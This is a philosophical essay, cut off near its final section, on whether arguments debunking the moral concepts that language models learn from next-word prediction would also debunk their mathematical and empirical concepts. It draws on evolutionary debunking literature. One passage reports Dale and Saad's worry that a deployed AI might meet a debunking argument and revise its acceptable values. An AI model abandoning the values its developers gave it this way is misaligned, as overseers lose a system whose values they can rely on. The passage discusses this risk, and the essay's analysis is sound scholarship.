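# Whether an argument that debunks the moral concepts of trained AI models also debunks their mathematical and empirical concepts

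## What it means to debunk a concept that training produced

A debunking argument uses a belief's origin to give people reason to stop relying on it, without showing that the belief is false. For about two decades, philosophers have aimed such arguments mainly at morality. They argue that people hold their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that the beliefs would have helped just as much had they been false. A similar argument can be made about large language models. A model has something that works like a concept of wrongness, which it acquired through training that scores it on how well it predicts text. It learned arithmetic and physics through the same training. If that origin discredits the moral concept, it may also discredit the mathematical and empirical ones, and anyone who accepts the argument about morality would then have to give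 up concepts that nobody wants to give up. Philosophers call this reply a companions-in-guilt argument. Whether it works depends on what training does to a model and on what debunking is meant to establish.

### How next-word prediction shapes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter to the argument.) Engineers start with random parameters and a corpus, the body of text on which they train the model. At each position in the corpus they compare the model's probabilities with the word that actually follows, and compute an error score called the loss:

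loss = −ln p(actual next word, given the words before it)

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. A model that gave the actual word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The training objective is the average loss over the corpus, which training adjusts the model to reduce. For every parameter, an algorithm works out whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and shifts the parameter in that direction.

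The training formula uses only the probability the model gave each possible next word and which word actually came next, so neither subject matter nor truth affects the result. Suppose the corpus contains "7 + 5 = 12" and "cruelty is wrong". If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.5 after "7 + 5 =", the loss is 0.693 nats. If it gives "12" a probability of 0.9 later in training, the loss is 0.105 nats. The losses are the same when the model gives those probabilities to "wrong" after "cruelty is". The corrections are also the same size. In the standard design, the push on the actual word's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so the push is five times as strong at 0.5 as at 0.9 in both cases.

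A language model minimizes its training loss by matching how often each word follows a given opening in its training text. If 70 percent of the passages that begin a certain way continue with one word and 30 percent with another, the model reaches the lowest possible average loss, about 0.611 nats, by assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This holds even if the minority word is the correct one. A model trained on a corpus in which everybody writes "7 + 5 = 13" will predict 13. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* describes some philosophers' charge that language models' outputs are bullshit in the technical sense, meaning statements produced with indifference to whether they are true. If the charge rests only on the loss, it applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics.

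After this stage, developers usually train the model on human approval. In this step, as Lu (2026) describes it in *Meta-ethics and AI*, a second model learns from human raters and then guides the first towards responses the raters prefer. Developers also train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums and computer code. Ethical justifications lack rule-based verifiers of this kind, according to *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026).

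### Belief pills

The usual illustration of debunking comes from the philosopher Richard Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) and involves two imaginary pills. One makes whoever swallows it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and the other makes them believe he won. Joyce holds that someone who learns they took the first pill should start to doubt that Napoleon lost. Napoleon did lose, but the pill would have produced the same belief whatever had happened in the battle. The blog post *On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* (2009) sets out the pair of pills as an example of reasoning its author distrusts.

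Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use the example of a pill that makes people believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. A believer who learns about the pill loses the justification for this belief, though it could still be true by coincidence (one species does grow wild there). The information about the pill is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without being evidence for the opposite. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, gives the everyday example of a wall that looks green to me before I learn that I am red-green colour blind. I have no new reason to think that the wall is red, but I can no longer rely on how it looks, and looking again will not help. If I had instead watched someone paint the wall red, I would have evidence that my belief was false.

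Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same two steps in debunking arguments across philosophy. The explanatory premise is that the facts in some domain neither explain people's beliefs about it nor are connected with those beliefs in some other suitable way. The epistemic premise is that, without such a connection, the beliefs lose their epistemic standing. Korman's opening example is a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about distant planets. Philosophers have made such arguments about colour, causation, religion, free will, the flow of time, and mathematics. In mathematics, the argument is that numbers, if they are abstract objects, cannot influence anybody's beliefs. Korman also stresses that debunking by itself never establishes that a domain has no facts or that the beliefs about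 it are inaccurate.

### The evolutionary originals

The two most discussed versions of the argument against morality reach different conclusions. Both concern moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, starts from the premise that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Creatures that treated a danger to their lives as a reason to seek it out left few descendants. Had humans evolved more like lions, males might often feel that circumstances called for killing another male's young. Realists, who hold that moral truths are independent of human attitudes, have to explain how this influence relates to those truths. If there is no relation, human values would match the moral truths only by luck, as a boat pushed by wind and tide would reach Bermuda only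 by luck. Street argues that careful reflection does not help, because people can only assess some of their value judgements in the light of others, which the same forces shaped. If there is a relation, it could be that ancestors who grasped moral truths had more surviving children. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it poor science. On a rival explanation, the adaptive link account, the judgements helped ancestors reproduce because they tied circumstances to useful responses, such as returning help. Street argues that this explains the same judgements more clearly, without assuming independent moral truths. She concludes that realism should be rejected and that moral truth depends on human attitudes, though she warns that her evolutionary premises are speculative.

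Joyce's conclusion is more sceptical. He hypothesises that moral thinking comes from an innate capacity that evolved because it fostered cooperation. A creature that believes it *must* help its neighbours is more dependable than one that merely wants to, since the latter may be tired or tempted. This explains why people believe in obligations without assuming that any exist. Joyce infers that moral beliefs are "products of a process that is entirely independent of their truth", and that people have no grounds either way for keeping them. *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile* (2011), which quotes the passage, rejects the inference, arguing that a developed morality can put an evolved moral sense to new uses.

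### Putting the training objective in place of natural selection

Applied to a language model, the argument runs like this:

1. A model has the concept of wrongness it has because that concept lowered its loss on the corpus and later raised its scores with human raters.
2. How far a concept lowers the loss depends on what people wrote. Which acts are really wrong does not enter the calculation.
3. So the concept's origin gives no reason to think that it tracks moral facts.
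4. So anyone who learns of this origin should stop relying on the concept as a guide to what is wrong.

The first premise is better supported than its evolutionary counterpart. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises many empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses of Street and Joyce, whereas the loss function is known because engineers wrote it. The influence is also more direct. Street concedes that natural selection could hardly have acted on full-fledged moral judgements, since people do not inherit them. It acted on unreflective tendencies, which then influenced the judgements. Training adjusts a model's parameters directly on sentences such as "cruelty is wrong". Still, the loss function does not determine which internal mechanism a model develops, since quite different mechanisms can earn the same score.

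The step from 2 to 3 is weaker. The model learns about moral facts, if there are any, through the people who wrote the corpus. If those people have some understanding of right and wrong, their text reflects it, and a model could acquire it by learning to predict the text. The debunker therefore needs a further claim. One option is to follow Street or Joyce and claim that the writers' moral beliefs did not track the truth to begin with, but then the conclusion rests mainly on the older argument about humans, and training adds little to it. The other is to claim that training loses the truth even when the writers had it, but it is hard to claim this about morality without also claiming it about chemistry.

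### Two things that could be wrong with a concept

Premise 3 conflates two objections that McKay separates in the human case. The first is that moral concepts are unlikely to pick out any mind-independent property. The second is that, even if such properties exist, people's dispositions to apply the concepts are unlikely to match the cases where the properties are present.

Both complaints also apply to learned concepts, meaning internal features of a model that respond to a class of cases and affect what the model says about them. A model trained only on the records of witch trials would acquire a feature for witches. That feature might predict very well whom the courts condemned, but it would pick out no witches, because there were none. A model trained only on old natural histories that class whales as fish would have a concept of fish that refers to something real but wrongly includes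 whales. More and better examples could correct the second model's concept, but they would only make the first model better at predicting whom courts condemn.

Evidence about real models bears more on the second complaint than on the first. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers could read moral categories from a model's internal activations with a simple linear rule, most clearly in its middle layers. This suggests that such categories can form without explicit moral supervision. The finding is good evidence that models have moral concepts in the sense just given, but it does not answer the first complaint, because the witch feature would pass the same test. The paper also warns that corpora of mostly English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This gives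 some support to the second complaint, because a concept skewed towards one group of societies may well misclassify cases that others judge correctly.

### Whose trust is at stake

The trust in question is human trust in what a model represents and says, so a debunking argument can apply whether or not models have beliefs in the full sense. A thermometer has no beliefs, but a person who learns that somebody glued its needle at 20 degrees has an undercutting defeater for the reading.

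Debunking a trained model's concepts is different from debunking the claim that it has a mind, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues discuss in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They examine the argument that a model's training history makes talk of reasoning or understanding superfluous, because next-word prediction is enough to explain what the model does. They reply that accepting one explanation often doesn't require rejecting the other. Next-word prediction on broad data includes many particular tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. So we can't conclude that a model cannot do arithmetic just because it was trained to predict words. The reply helps less with ethics. Completing "cruelty is" may count as a moral task in the same way, but a model can do it perfectly by learning what people call wrong, and whether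 people are right to call it wrong is the point in dispute. Lu argues that current models do not reason morally, because they produce apparent moral judgements by efficient next-word prediction and cannot derive the principles they should abide by. Even if that is correct, the judgements could be reliable, as a good almanac is reliable about tides.

Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary debunking bears in three ways on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. It may undermine the claim that people know any values worth giving to an AI. It constrains which values a solution should choose, for example by discrediting a bias in favour of one's own species. And it can disrupt a system that already has acceptable values, if the system meets a debunking argument after deployment and revises them. This third case is close to debunking by training. An AI that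 is sensitive to the causal origins of its values will recognise that human trainers are among them, and that humans often shape the values of others in ways that do not track truth. Dale and Saad compare this with a strict upbringing that backfires. They would rather have systems that respond too little to such arguments than too much, because a mistaken revision could be catastrophic, while a missed one can usually be made later. They do not claim that the arguments are sound, and they note the objection that the arguments overgeneralise to other beliefs.

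*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that, if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent could discover the moral truths for itself. It compares this to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result by a correct proof. The comparison assumes that a trained system's access to morality is like its access to mathematics. Anyone who wants to debunk the system's moral concepts but not its mathematical ones has to deny this.

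### Five claims to test the comparison

"Mathematics", "science" and "morality" are each too broad to compare as wholes. Five particular claims, all of which a model meets in its corpus, allow a finer comparison:

- 1 + 1 = 2. Almost every text agrees on it, and a child can check it with pebbles.
- The axiom of choice. This principle of set theory holds that for any collection of non-empty sets, however large, there is a way of choosing one member from each. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the other standard axioms, if consistent, neither refute it nor prove it, so mathematicians who accept it need some reason other than a proof from those axioms.
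- The inverse-square law of gravity. Double the distance between two bodies and the pull between them falls to a quarter. Einstein's theory corrects the law slightly, which makes it a useful case of a claim that is extremely accurate without being exactly true.
- Smoking causes cancer. This is a causal claim about populations, and for decades the tobacco industry published text that disputed it.
- Cruelty is wrong. Hardly anyone denies it, so a debunker who wants to reach it cannot simply point to moral disagreement.

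## The argument that mathematics and science would fall with morality

Very little in the four-step argument against a model's concept of wrongness has to do with wrongness. Put "prime number" or "cause" in its place and the steps read much the same. The companions-in-guilt reply turns this observation into an argument:

1. Training on the objective produced the model's moral concepts.
2. The objective rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true.
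3. If a process that does not reward truth produced a concept, then learning this undercuts the concept.
4. Training on the same objective produced the model's concepts of arithmetic, physics and causation.
5. Learning about their origin does not undercut the model's concepts of arithmetic, physics and causation.
6. So one of the earlier premises is false.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that learning about training undercuts a model's arithmetic. Premise 5 contradicts this, so these four premises cannot all be true. Premise 1 is not needed for this contradiction. It is on the list because the first three premises together imply the debunker's conclusion about morality, so anyone who rejects premise 3 to defend arithmetic can no longer draw that conclusion from them.

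Premises 2 and 4 are hard to reject, since they describe what engineers do. They need one qualification, since the later training on checkable sums and code does reward correct answers. But models could already do simple sums without it, and no program can check whether smoking causes cancer. The dispute is therefore mostly about premises 3 and 5, and there are three ways out:

- Drop the debunking. Someone who rejects premise 3 outright keeps the model's arithmetic and loses this argument against its moral concepts. The moral concepts may still be bad ones for some other reason.
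- Accept wide scepticism. Someone who rejects premise 5 stops relying on the model's moral, mathematical and empirical concepts alike.
- Find an asymmetry. This means replacing premise 3 with a narrower principle that reaches only the moral concepts. The principle might make an exception for concepts whose use people can check independently, for concepts that help with prediction, or for concepts on which people agree.

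One objection to evolutionary debunking has little force when applied to trained models. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that natural selection explains why the world contains people with certain moral beliefs, but not how any one of them came to hold those beliefs. In an example it borrows from the philosopher Elliott Sober, every child in a classroom can read at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. This explains why the room contains no weaker readers, but not how Katie, one of the children, learned to read. A belief's history bears on whether Katie knows something only if it is the history of how she came to believe it. Training is a history of this kind, because the algorithm changed the individual model's parameters through repeated corrections. But the same corrections produced the model's arithmetic, so this supports premise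 4 as much as premise 1.

### Analogy and entailment

*Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* (Cowie, 2018) distinguishes two ways of arguing that an attack on morality would wrongly undermine other subjects too. An argument by analogy points to a feature that moral judgements share with other judgements. For example, if widespread disagreement showed that there are no moral facts, it would also show that there are no religious facts, even though God either exists or does not. An argument by entailment claims that the other subject depends on morality. Some philosophers hold that ordinary scientific practice presupposes moral facts. If they are right, an argument that there are no moral facts would also undermine science, even if moral and scientific judgements have little in common.

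The parity argument is an argument by analogy. Nothing about cruelty follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a model could in principle have good arithmetic and no moral concepts. The concepts only share an origin, and a shared feature may prove less than it seems to. Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, illustrates this with "girds", imaginary silvery birds with gills that weigh about 500 grams. Someone who doubts that girds exist will not be persuaded by hearing that some vegetables weigh 500 grams or that many fish are silvery, because neither the weight nor the colour was the reason for the doubt. Hearing that fish have gills doesn't help either, because gills are a reason for doubt only in an animal that spends its life in the air.

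Learning from text may do no harm to a model's concepts on subjects where the facts have shaped what people write, and a great deal of harm where they have not. If so, premise 3 is false as it stands, and the shared origin of a model's moral and arithmetical concepts is not enough to show that an argument debunking its moral concepts also debunks its arithmetical ones. But the debunker would then have to show that the facts shaped what people wrote about arithmetic and not what they wrote about ethics.

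Cowie assesses these arguments by asking whether the other subject shares morality's troublesome feature, and how much we would lose by giving that subject up. Morality and mathematics seem more likely to share the feature in trained models than in humans, because a language model's moral and mathematical concepts come from the same formula applied to the same corpus, while evolution may have shaped our moral and numerical abilities in different ways. Joyce argues that our ancestors' sums helped them only when the sums were correct, though the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane disputes the contrast with morality.

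Suspending judgement on some claims would do much more harm than suspending it on others. Cowie and Rowland, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on parity arguments, call scepticism about mathematics deeply unattractive. They add that it is less implausible than it may seem, since philosophers of mathematics have independently asked how anybody could know about abstract objects. A person could suspend judgement on the axiom of choice with almost no effect on their life. Suspending judgement on whether smoking causes cancer could lead to deaths, so the parity argument is stronger when it includes science than when it relies on mathematics alone.

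Losing trust in a model's arithmetic would also matter less than losing trust in human arithmetic, because we could use a calculator instead of the model but would have no alternative to our own. So the best support for premise 5 is probably that people have checked models' sums and found them mostly right. But this support is a problem for the parity argument, because it suggests where a debunker might look for an asymmetry.

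The defender of parity has to show that the debunking argument relies on an origin that moral concepts share with mathematical and empirical ones, and that giving up the others would be too great a loss. The debunker then has to name a difference between the concepts and explain why it bears on whether an origin undercuts a concept. Moral words may be shorter than mathematical ones in English, for example, but that difference is irrelevant. Even if the defender succeeds, Cowie notes, this would not show which of the sceptic's premises is false or explain how anyone could have moral knowledge, and a stubborn opponent can accept the parity and become a sceptic about mathematics too. Cowie doubts that the strategy generally works better than attacking the sceptic's premises directly, because showing that an argument overreaches has often proved just as complicated and controversial.

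### "Training explains it, so we need nothing more"

Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two forms of argument from a model's training. The first holds that training makes talk of the model's understanding superfluous. People also use this form against feelings, arguing that a model describes them because its corpus is full of such descriptions, so there is no need to suppose that it has any. The second, the exclusion argument, holds that a system with this kind of history cannot have the mental state at all. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, for instance, argued that a model's text cannot rest on communicative intent, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

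The superfluity form of the argument applies easily to moral facts. The training corpus explains why a model classes cruelty as wrong, so we need not suppose that cruelty *is* wrong. Unless it is qualified, the argument also applies to every other subject. For example, the corpus explains why the model continues "7 + 5 =" with "12", so by the same reasoning we need not suppose that 7 + 5 *is* 12.

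Grzankowski and colleagues make a related complaint about the debate over whether AI models have minds. They argue that an explanation based on next-word training is compatible with any output after the fact but cannot be used to predict one in advance, just as facts about matter in motion are compatible with everything people do. They compare this explanation with the hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe. In a standard test of this ability, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model is asked where Sally will look for it. If the model answers correctly because it can keep track of beliefs, it should also do well on other tests of the same ability. Knowing only that engineers trained it to predict text gives no reason to expect success or failure. The training explanation is simpler, but simplicity is a reason to prefer it only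 if the two explanations are otherwise equally good.

The same weakness matters for truth, because an explanation that fits true and false outputs equally well cannot show which concepts track the facts. It must also explain why the corpus contains the sentences it does. The corpus contains "Smoking causes cancer" because researchers found more cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and they found this because smoking causes cancer. It contains the tobacco industry's denials because the industry wanted to sell cigarettes. The fact that smoking causes cancer therefore helps explain the researchers' sentence but not the denials, although the training formula treated both kinds of sentence alike.

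Grzankowski and colleagues allow that training may debunk a model's reports of its own conscious experiences. People who wrote "I am in pain" were describing their own pain, and no pain of the model's influenced what they wrote. The corpus can therefore explain the model's report without reference to any pain the model has. This example suggests that training would debunk moral concepts only if the wrongness of cruelty also had no influence on what people wrote, and the loss function does not establish this.

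An exclusion argument against a model's moral concepts would also threaten its mathematical and empirical ones. If a model may lack the concept of wrongness because it has never suffered an injury or felt ashamed, it may also lack concepts of number and falling because it has never counted pebbles or dropped a stone. A debunker could reply that moral concepts require feelings, whereas understanding numbers doesn't require handling pebbles. That may be right, but it is a contested theory about concepts, and the argument would then depend on that theory rather than on the facts about training.

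### Relying on science to describe training

A debunker uses logarithms, facts about computers and causal claims about what changed the parameters to describe training. Scepticism that covered all of these would remove the evidence for premises 1, 2 and 4.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made a famous argument of this kind about evolution in 1993. Its target is anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, which Plantinga defines as the view that there is no God or anything like God. Natural selection rewards behaviour, and Plantinga argues that false beliefs can produce useful behaviour. His example is a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to pet a tiger and believes that the best way to pet it is to run away. Paul gets away as fast as someone who believes that tigers are dangerous. Write R for the claim that human faculties are reliable, N for naturalism and E for evolution. Plantinga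 holds that the probability

P(R | N & E)

is either low or impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts N and E then has a defeater for trusting their own faculties, and so for every belief those faculties produced, including the belief in N and E. Plantinga does not recommend scepticism. He concludes that it is irrational to accept the combination.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that Plantinga had not shown that creatures with such odd beliefs ever existed for selection to favour, or that they would have done as well as creatures with true beliefs. It is also hard to imagine a whole system of beliefs like Paul's working day after day. This reply applies only partly to language models. A model has to predict an enormous variety of sentences, so it is unlikely to succeed through a bizarre mechanism that happens to suit a few of them. But the variety only forces it to be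 good at predicting what people write, which may be false.

A more important difference is that the debunker is usually a person, and people did not learn about logarithms by next-word prediction. A person can consistently distrust everything a language model produces while trusting the mathematics used to describe its training. Wide scepticism undermines itself only under further conditions. If premise 3 stays as general as it is above, it also applies to natural selection, which does not reward truth as such, and the debunker's own faculties then come under suspicion, as in Plantinga's argument.

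The argument also undermines itself if a model applies it to its own concepts. The model would have to use its concepts of logarithm, corpus and cause to follow the description of training. If training undercuts those concepts, it also undercuts the model's grounds for accepting the description, and without the description the model has no reason to doubt the concepts. So the model could not settle on scepticism about its mathematical and empirical concepts as well as its moral ones, though a person could be this sceptical about the model's concepts.

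An argument that attacks only moral concepts avoids this circle, because its description of training contains no moral premises. But it still relies on standards of evidence. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova makes this point against Street, who extended her own argument from practical reasons to reasons for belief. For example, people take the fact that every tiger they have met ate meat as a reason to believe that the next one will. If evolution discredited beliefs about what is a reason for what, the debunker could no longer offer the evolutionary story as a reason to doubt anything. Training shaped a model's standards of evidence as well as its moral concepts, and premise 3 as stated applies to both.

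### Evidence of error and the lack of an independent guarantee

Vavova argues that debunkers shift between two principles. The first, No Good, requires people to give up a belief unless they have good reason to think it is true. The second, Good, requires them to give it up only if they have good reason to think it is mistaken. Under both principles, a good reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question.

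The principle No Good makes morality easy to debunk, because people who set aside all their moral beliefs have nothing left with which to show that any of them is true. Vavova replies that perception would fail the same test. People can check their eyes against their ears, but if they set aside all their senses at once, they have nothing to check with and also lose the scientific evidence for evolution. No Good would debunk beliefs about every subject, even if nobody knew anything about the origins of human beliefs.

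People can test a model's arithmetic from outside, for instance with pebbles, and they can also compare the model's verdict on cruelty with their own. A debunker who exempts arithmetic because of the first check but rejects the second must already have some ground for distrusting human moral judgement. If that ground is No Good, it also counts against the pebble test, since people have no independent reason to trust all their faculties for seeing and counting pebbles either.

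Arguments from the number of possible alternatives have the same defect. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, Vavova (2014) finds Street arguing that, because there are infinitely many coherent systems of values and at most one is right, the chance that ours is right is tiny. This reasoning applies equally to whole systems of belief, including beliefs about physics. Someone might similarly argue that a language model trained on a different corpus would have had a different concept of wrongness. That is true, but a different corpus would also have produced a different answer to 7 + 5. Vavova compares such arguments with a sceptic who points out that our senses might deceive us but has done no tests. She thinks a debunker should be more like an optometrist, whose tests show that a particular patient is probably colour-blind.

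To debunk a model's moral concepts, a debunker has to show that training aims at something other than moral truth, and also that what it aims at differs from moral truth. Training aims at matching text, so the debunker needs evidence that what people write about right and wrong differs from what is right and wrong. Many old texts defend slavery, for example, and a model that learned its concept of wrongness from them alone would be mistaken. But people know this because they believe that slavery is wrong. Vavova makes the same point about evolution. Suspicion of people who look different may once have been adaptive, and we see that evolution led people astray here only because we rely on a moral belief about discrimination. A debunker who sets aside every moral belief can't rule out that morality requires us to throw ourselves off cliffs, and so can't tell whether a process led towards the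 truth or away from it.

Good does support debunking on a smaller scale. Vavova cites studies in which people favoured job applicants with stereotypically white names over those with stereotypically black names, although the CVs were otherwise identical. People who learn of this have reason to doubt their own rankings of candidates, because they already believe that a name is irrelevant to the job. If a model's rankings changed with the name, people would have the same reason to distrust them. This kind of debunking also works outside ethics. If developers had trained a model mainly on the tobacco industry's publications, epidemiological knowledge would give people enough reason to distrust its statements about smoking. Vavova's rule of thumb is that the more ambitious a debunking argument is, the less potential strength it has.

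A more ambitious debunker could reply that error can be likely even when people know nothing about the subject. Suppose the answer to some question is a whole number from 0 to 36, and somebody picks an answer by spinning a roulette wheel with 37 pockets. Whatever the question, the chosen answer has a 36/37 probability of being wrong. So it seems that people can sometimes have evidence of error about a subject without having beliefs about it. This helps the debunker only if what people wrote about morality was as unconnected with the moral facts as the wheel is with the answer. People wrote about cruelty after seeing it, suffering it and arguing about it. Perhaps none of that connected their writing to moral facts, but the debunker then has to explain how counting things and watching people fall ill connected their writing to facts about numbers and disease.

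## Whether truth helps explain why a model learned a concept

Debunkers who want to spare arithmetic usually argue that true beliefs about numbers helped our ancestors survive because they were true, while moral beliefs would have helped just as much had they been false. If so, truth helps explain why we hold our arithmetical beliefs but not our moral ones. Gilbert Harman drew a related contrast in 1977, writing that scientists use mathematical principles to explain their observations but never seem to need moral ones. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments: Mathematics, Logic, and Modal Security*, uses the name Harman's Thesis for the claim that one can fully explain our moral beliefs without assuming that any of them is true. He finds it relatively uncontroversial, though some realists deny it. William FitzPatrick, whose view McKay discusses, holds that people condemn the Taliban's treatment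 of girls because it is wrong and they have grasped why.

### Why true sums seem to pay

Joyce accepts that natural selection may have given humans an inborn faculty for simple arithmetic, as it may have given them a moral sense. He does not think this discredits arithmetic, because we have "no grasp" of how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped anyone reproduce unless it is true. He agrees that if his argument also showed this belief to be unjustified, that would reduce the argument to absurdity. In a passage that De Cruz (2016) quotes in *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 really is 5.

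McKay extends the contrast to all the judgements people reason from outside ethics. Primates that are bad at logic or at spotting causes die sooner because they misjudge their surroundings. But the belief that caring for one's young is good helps offspring survive by getting parents to look after them, which it would do even if it were false. Our ancestors knew no quantum physics, but McKay argues that people reached it by reflecting on rudimentary judgements that selection had kept accurate, whereas moral reflection starts from judgements that were under no selective pressure to be accurate.

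This explanation fits the inverse-square law better than the axiom of choice. Physicists inferred the law from the observed motions of the planets. Nobody can reason in the same way from facts about pebbles to the axiom of choice, because the other standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. Being right about infinite collections of sets also never helped a primate survive.

### Two lions behind the bushes

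Clarke-Doane denies that the truth of 1 + 1 = 2 did any work even for the ancestors. He first set out the argument in *Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge* (2012):

1. One lion hides to the left and another to the right. An ancestor who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 stays behind the bushes. A second ancestor, who believes that 1 + 1 = 0, walks out, and the lions eat him.
2. To explain why the cautious ancestor did better, it seems we have to say that 1 + 1 really is 2.
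3. But "1 + 1 = 2" is a sentence about numbers. It says that addition takes the number 1 and itself to the number 2. Realists about mathematics think that numbers are abstract objects, which have no location and cannot bite.
4. What made it dangerous to walk out was that there was a lion on the left and a different lion on the right. We can state this, and everything that follows from it, without mentioning numbers.
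5. So suppose that 1 + 1 had been 0, while the logical truths about lions stayed as they are. The second ancestor's arithmetic would now be correct, and the lions would still eat him.

Step 4 relies on first-order logic, the logic of "every", "some", "not" and "is the same thing as", applied to individual objects. Write L for "is a lion on the left" and R for "is a lion on the right", with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". The truth that matters is then:

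[∃x(Lx ∧ ∀z(Lz → z = x)) ∧ ∃y(Ry ∧ ∀z(Rz → z = y)) ∧ ¬∃x(Lx ∧ Rx)] → ∃x∃y[x ≠ y ∧ ∀z((Lz ∨ Rz) ↔ (z = x ∨ z = y))]

In words, if there is a lion on the left and no other lion there, and the same is true on the right, and no lion is on both sides, then there is a lion and a different lion, and no others on either side. The letters stand for lions, not numbers. Anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 will act as though this claim about lions is true, which is enough to make the belief useful.

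Joyce has answered that an explanation in terms of first-order logic still presupposes that the ancestors' arithmetical beliefs were true. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, replies that he does not know what this could mean unless Joyce thinks that truths of arithmetic are truths of first-order logic, which Joyce surely doesn't. Joyce also called the mathematical example a passing illustration that his argument did not need. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that debunking 1 + 1 = 2 would be absurd.

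### Berries, lionesses and Hume's Principle

A truth about lions explains one escape from lions, but Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong objected in 2012 that it does not explain the general fact that creatures who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 did better than those who did not, whether they were dealing with lions, cliffs or berries. Clarke-Doane considers three repairs. The first uses second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties at once, such as the statement that for any properties F, G and H, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H and no G is an H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. But philosophers often find knowledge of second-order logic as puzzling as knowledge of arithmetic. The second uses a schema, a template with blanks for F, G and H that yields a logical truth however the blanks are filled, but is not itself a claim about all properties. The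 third appeals to principles about parts and wholes. The schema looks like the best of the three, because selection acted only on particular encounters, and each encounter has its own filled-in template.

De Cruz objects that the lion story ignores how animals handle quantities. They seem to have two systems. One tracks up to three or four separate objects and fits first-order logic well. For larger groups, animals estimate. Rhesus monkeys cannot predict that 4 and 4 make exactly 8, but they can pick 8 when the options are 2, 4 and 8. When researchers in the Serengeti played lionesses the roars of three strangers, the probability that any lioness approached the recorder was 0.5 with four pride members present and close to 1 with seven. De Cruz argues that the best explanation is that the animals are tracking facts about numbers, such as that 7 is greater than 3, though she does not consider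 this decisive. The evidence does count against the idea that animals reason with something like the formula above. But Clarke-Doane's claim was about why a response benefits the animals. Attacking benefits them when the pride can match each intruder with a different lioness and have some left over, and we can say that without mentioning numbers.

Step 5 is open to a deeper objection. Leng argues in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* that we cannot coherently suppose that the facts about numbers were different while the facts about the lions stayed the same. Hume's Principle says that the number of Fs is the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs pair off with none left over. If that is part of what we mean by "number", then in a world where 1 + 1 = 0, one lion and another lion would make no lions, and it would have been safe to walk out. The arithmetical truth then cannot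 change without the truth about lions changing too, so it regains its place in the explanation.

Morality has no such principle. People can fully understand the word "good" and still disagree about any definition of it in descriptive terms. But Leng points out that most philosophers accept a weaker link, supervenience, which means that two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some natural respect. To imagine different moral facts, we therefore have to imagine different natural facts, and the debunker cannot assume, as the argument requires, that evolution would then have produced the same moral beliefs. This does not show, however, that our moral beliefs would have changed in line with the moral facts.

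### When an explanation implies a belief

Suppose the lion argument fails, and every explanation of why people believe that 1 + 1 = 2 implies that 1 + 1 = 2. Clarke-Doane argues that the debunker still has not shown that arithmetic is better off than morality, because justifying a belief is different from explaining why beliefs of that kind are reliable. If a well-supported theory implies that 1 + 1 = 2, the evidence for the theory may also be evidence for the sum. That helps justify the belief, but it doesn't explain why people's beliefs about numbers so regularly match the facts when numbers cannot affect anybody.

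He illustrates the gap with logical beliefs. Every explanation implies every truth of logic, so an explanation of why someone holds a true logical belief will also imply that the belief is true. This implication is trivial and doesn't explain how people came to be good at logic. In a passage Clarke-Doane quotes, the philosopher Mark Steiner notes that much the same is true of arithmetic, since any causal theory of why we believe its axioms will itself contain those axioms.

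An engineer who explains why a language model answers "12" to 7 + 5 has to add up losses and calculate the sizes of corrections, so the explanation contains ordinary arithmetic and implies that 7 + 5 = 12. The same is true of an explanation of why another model, trained on a corpus full of "7 + 5 = 13", answers "13". If this kind of explanation fits the reliable and unreliable models equally well, it can't show that the first is reliable. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), Clarke-Doane maintains the wider conclusion that even the genealogy of our moral beliefs does not establish a lack of parity with mathematics.

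### From the fact to the model

For a model we can trace the route by which a truth might have shaped a concept:

fact → writer's belief → text → model

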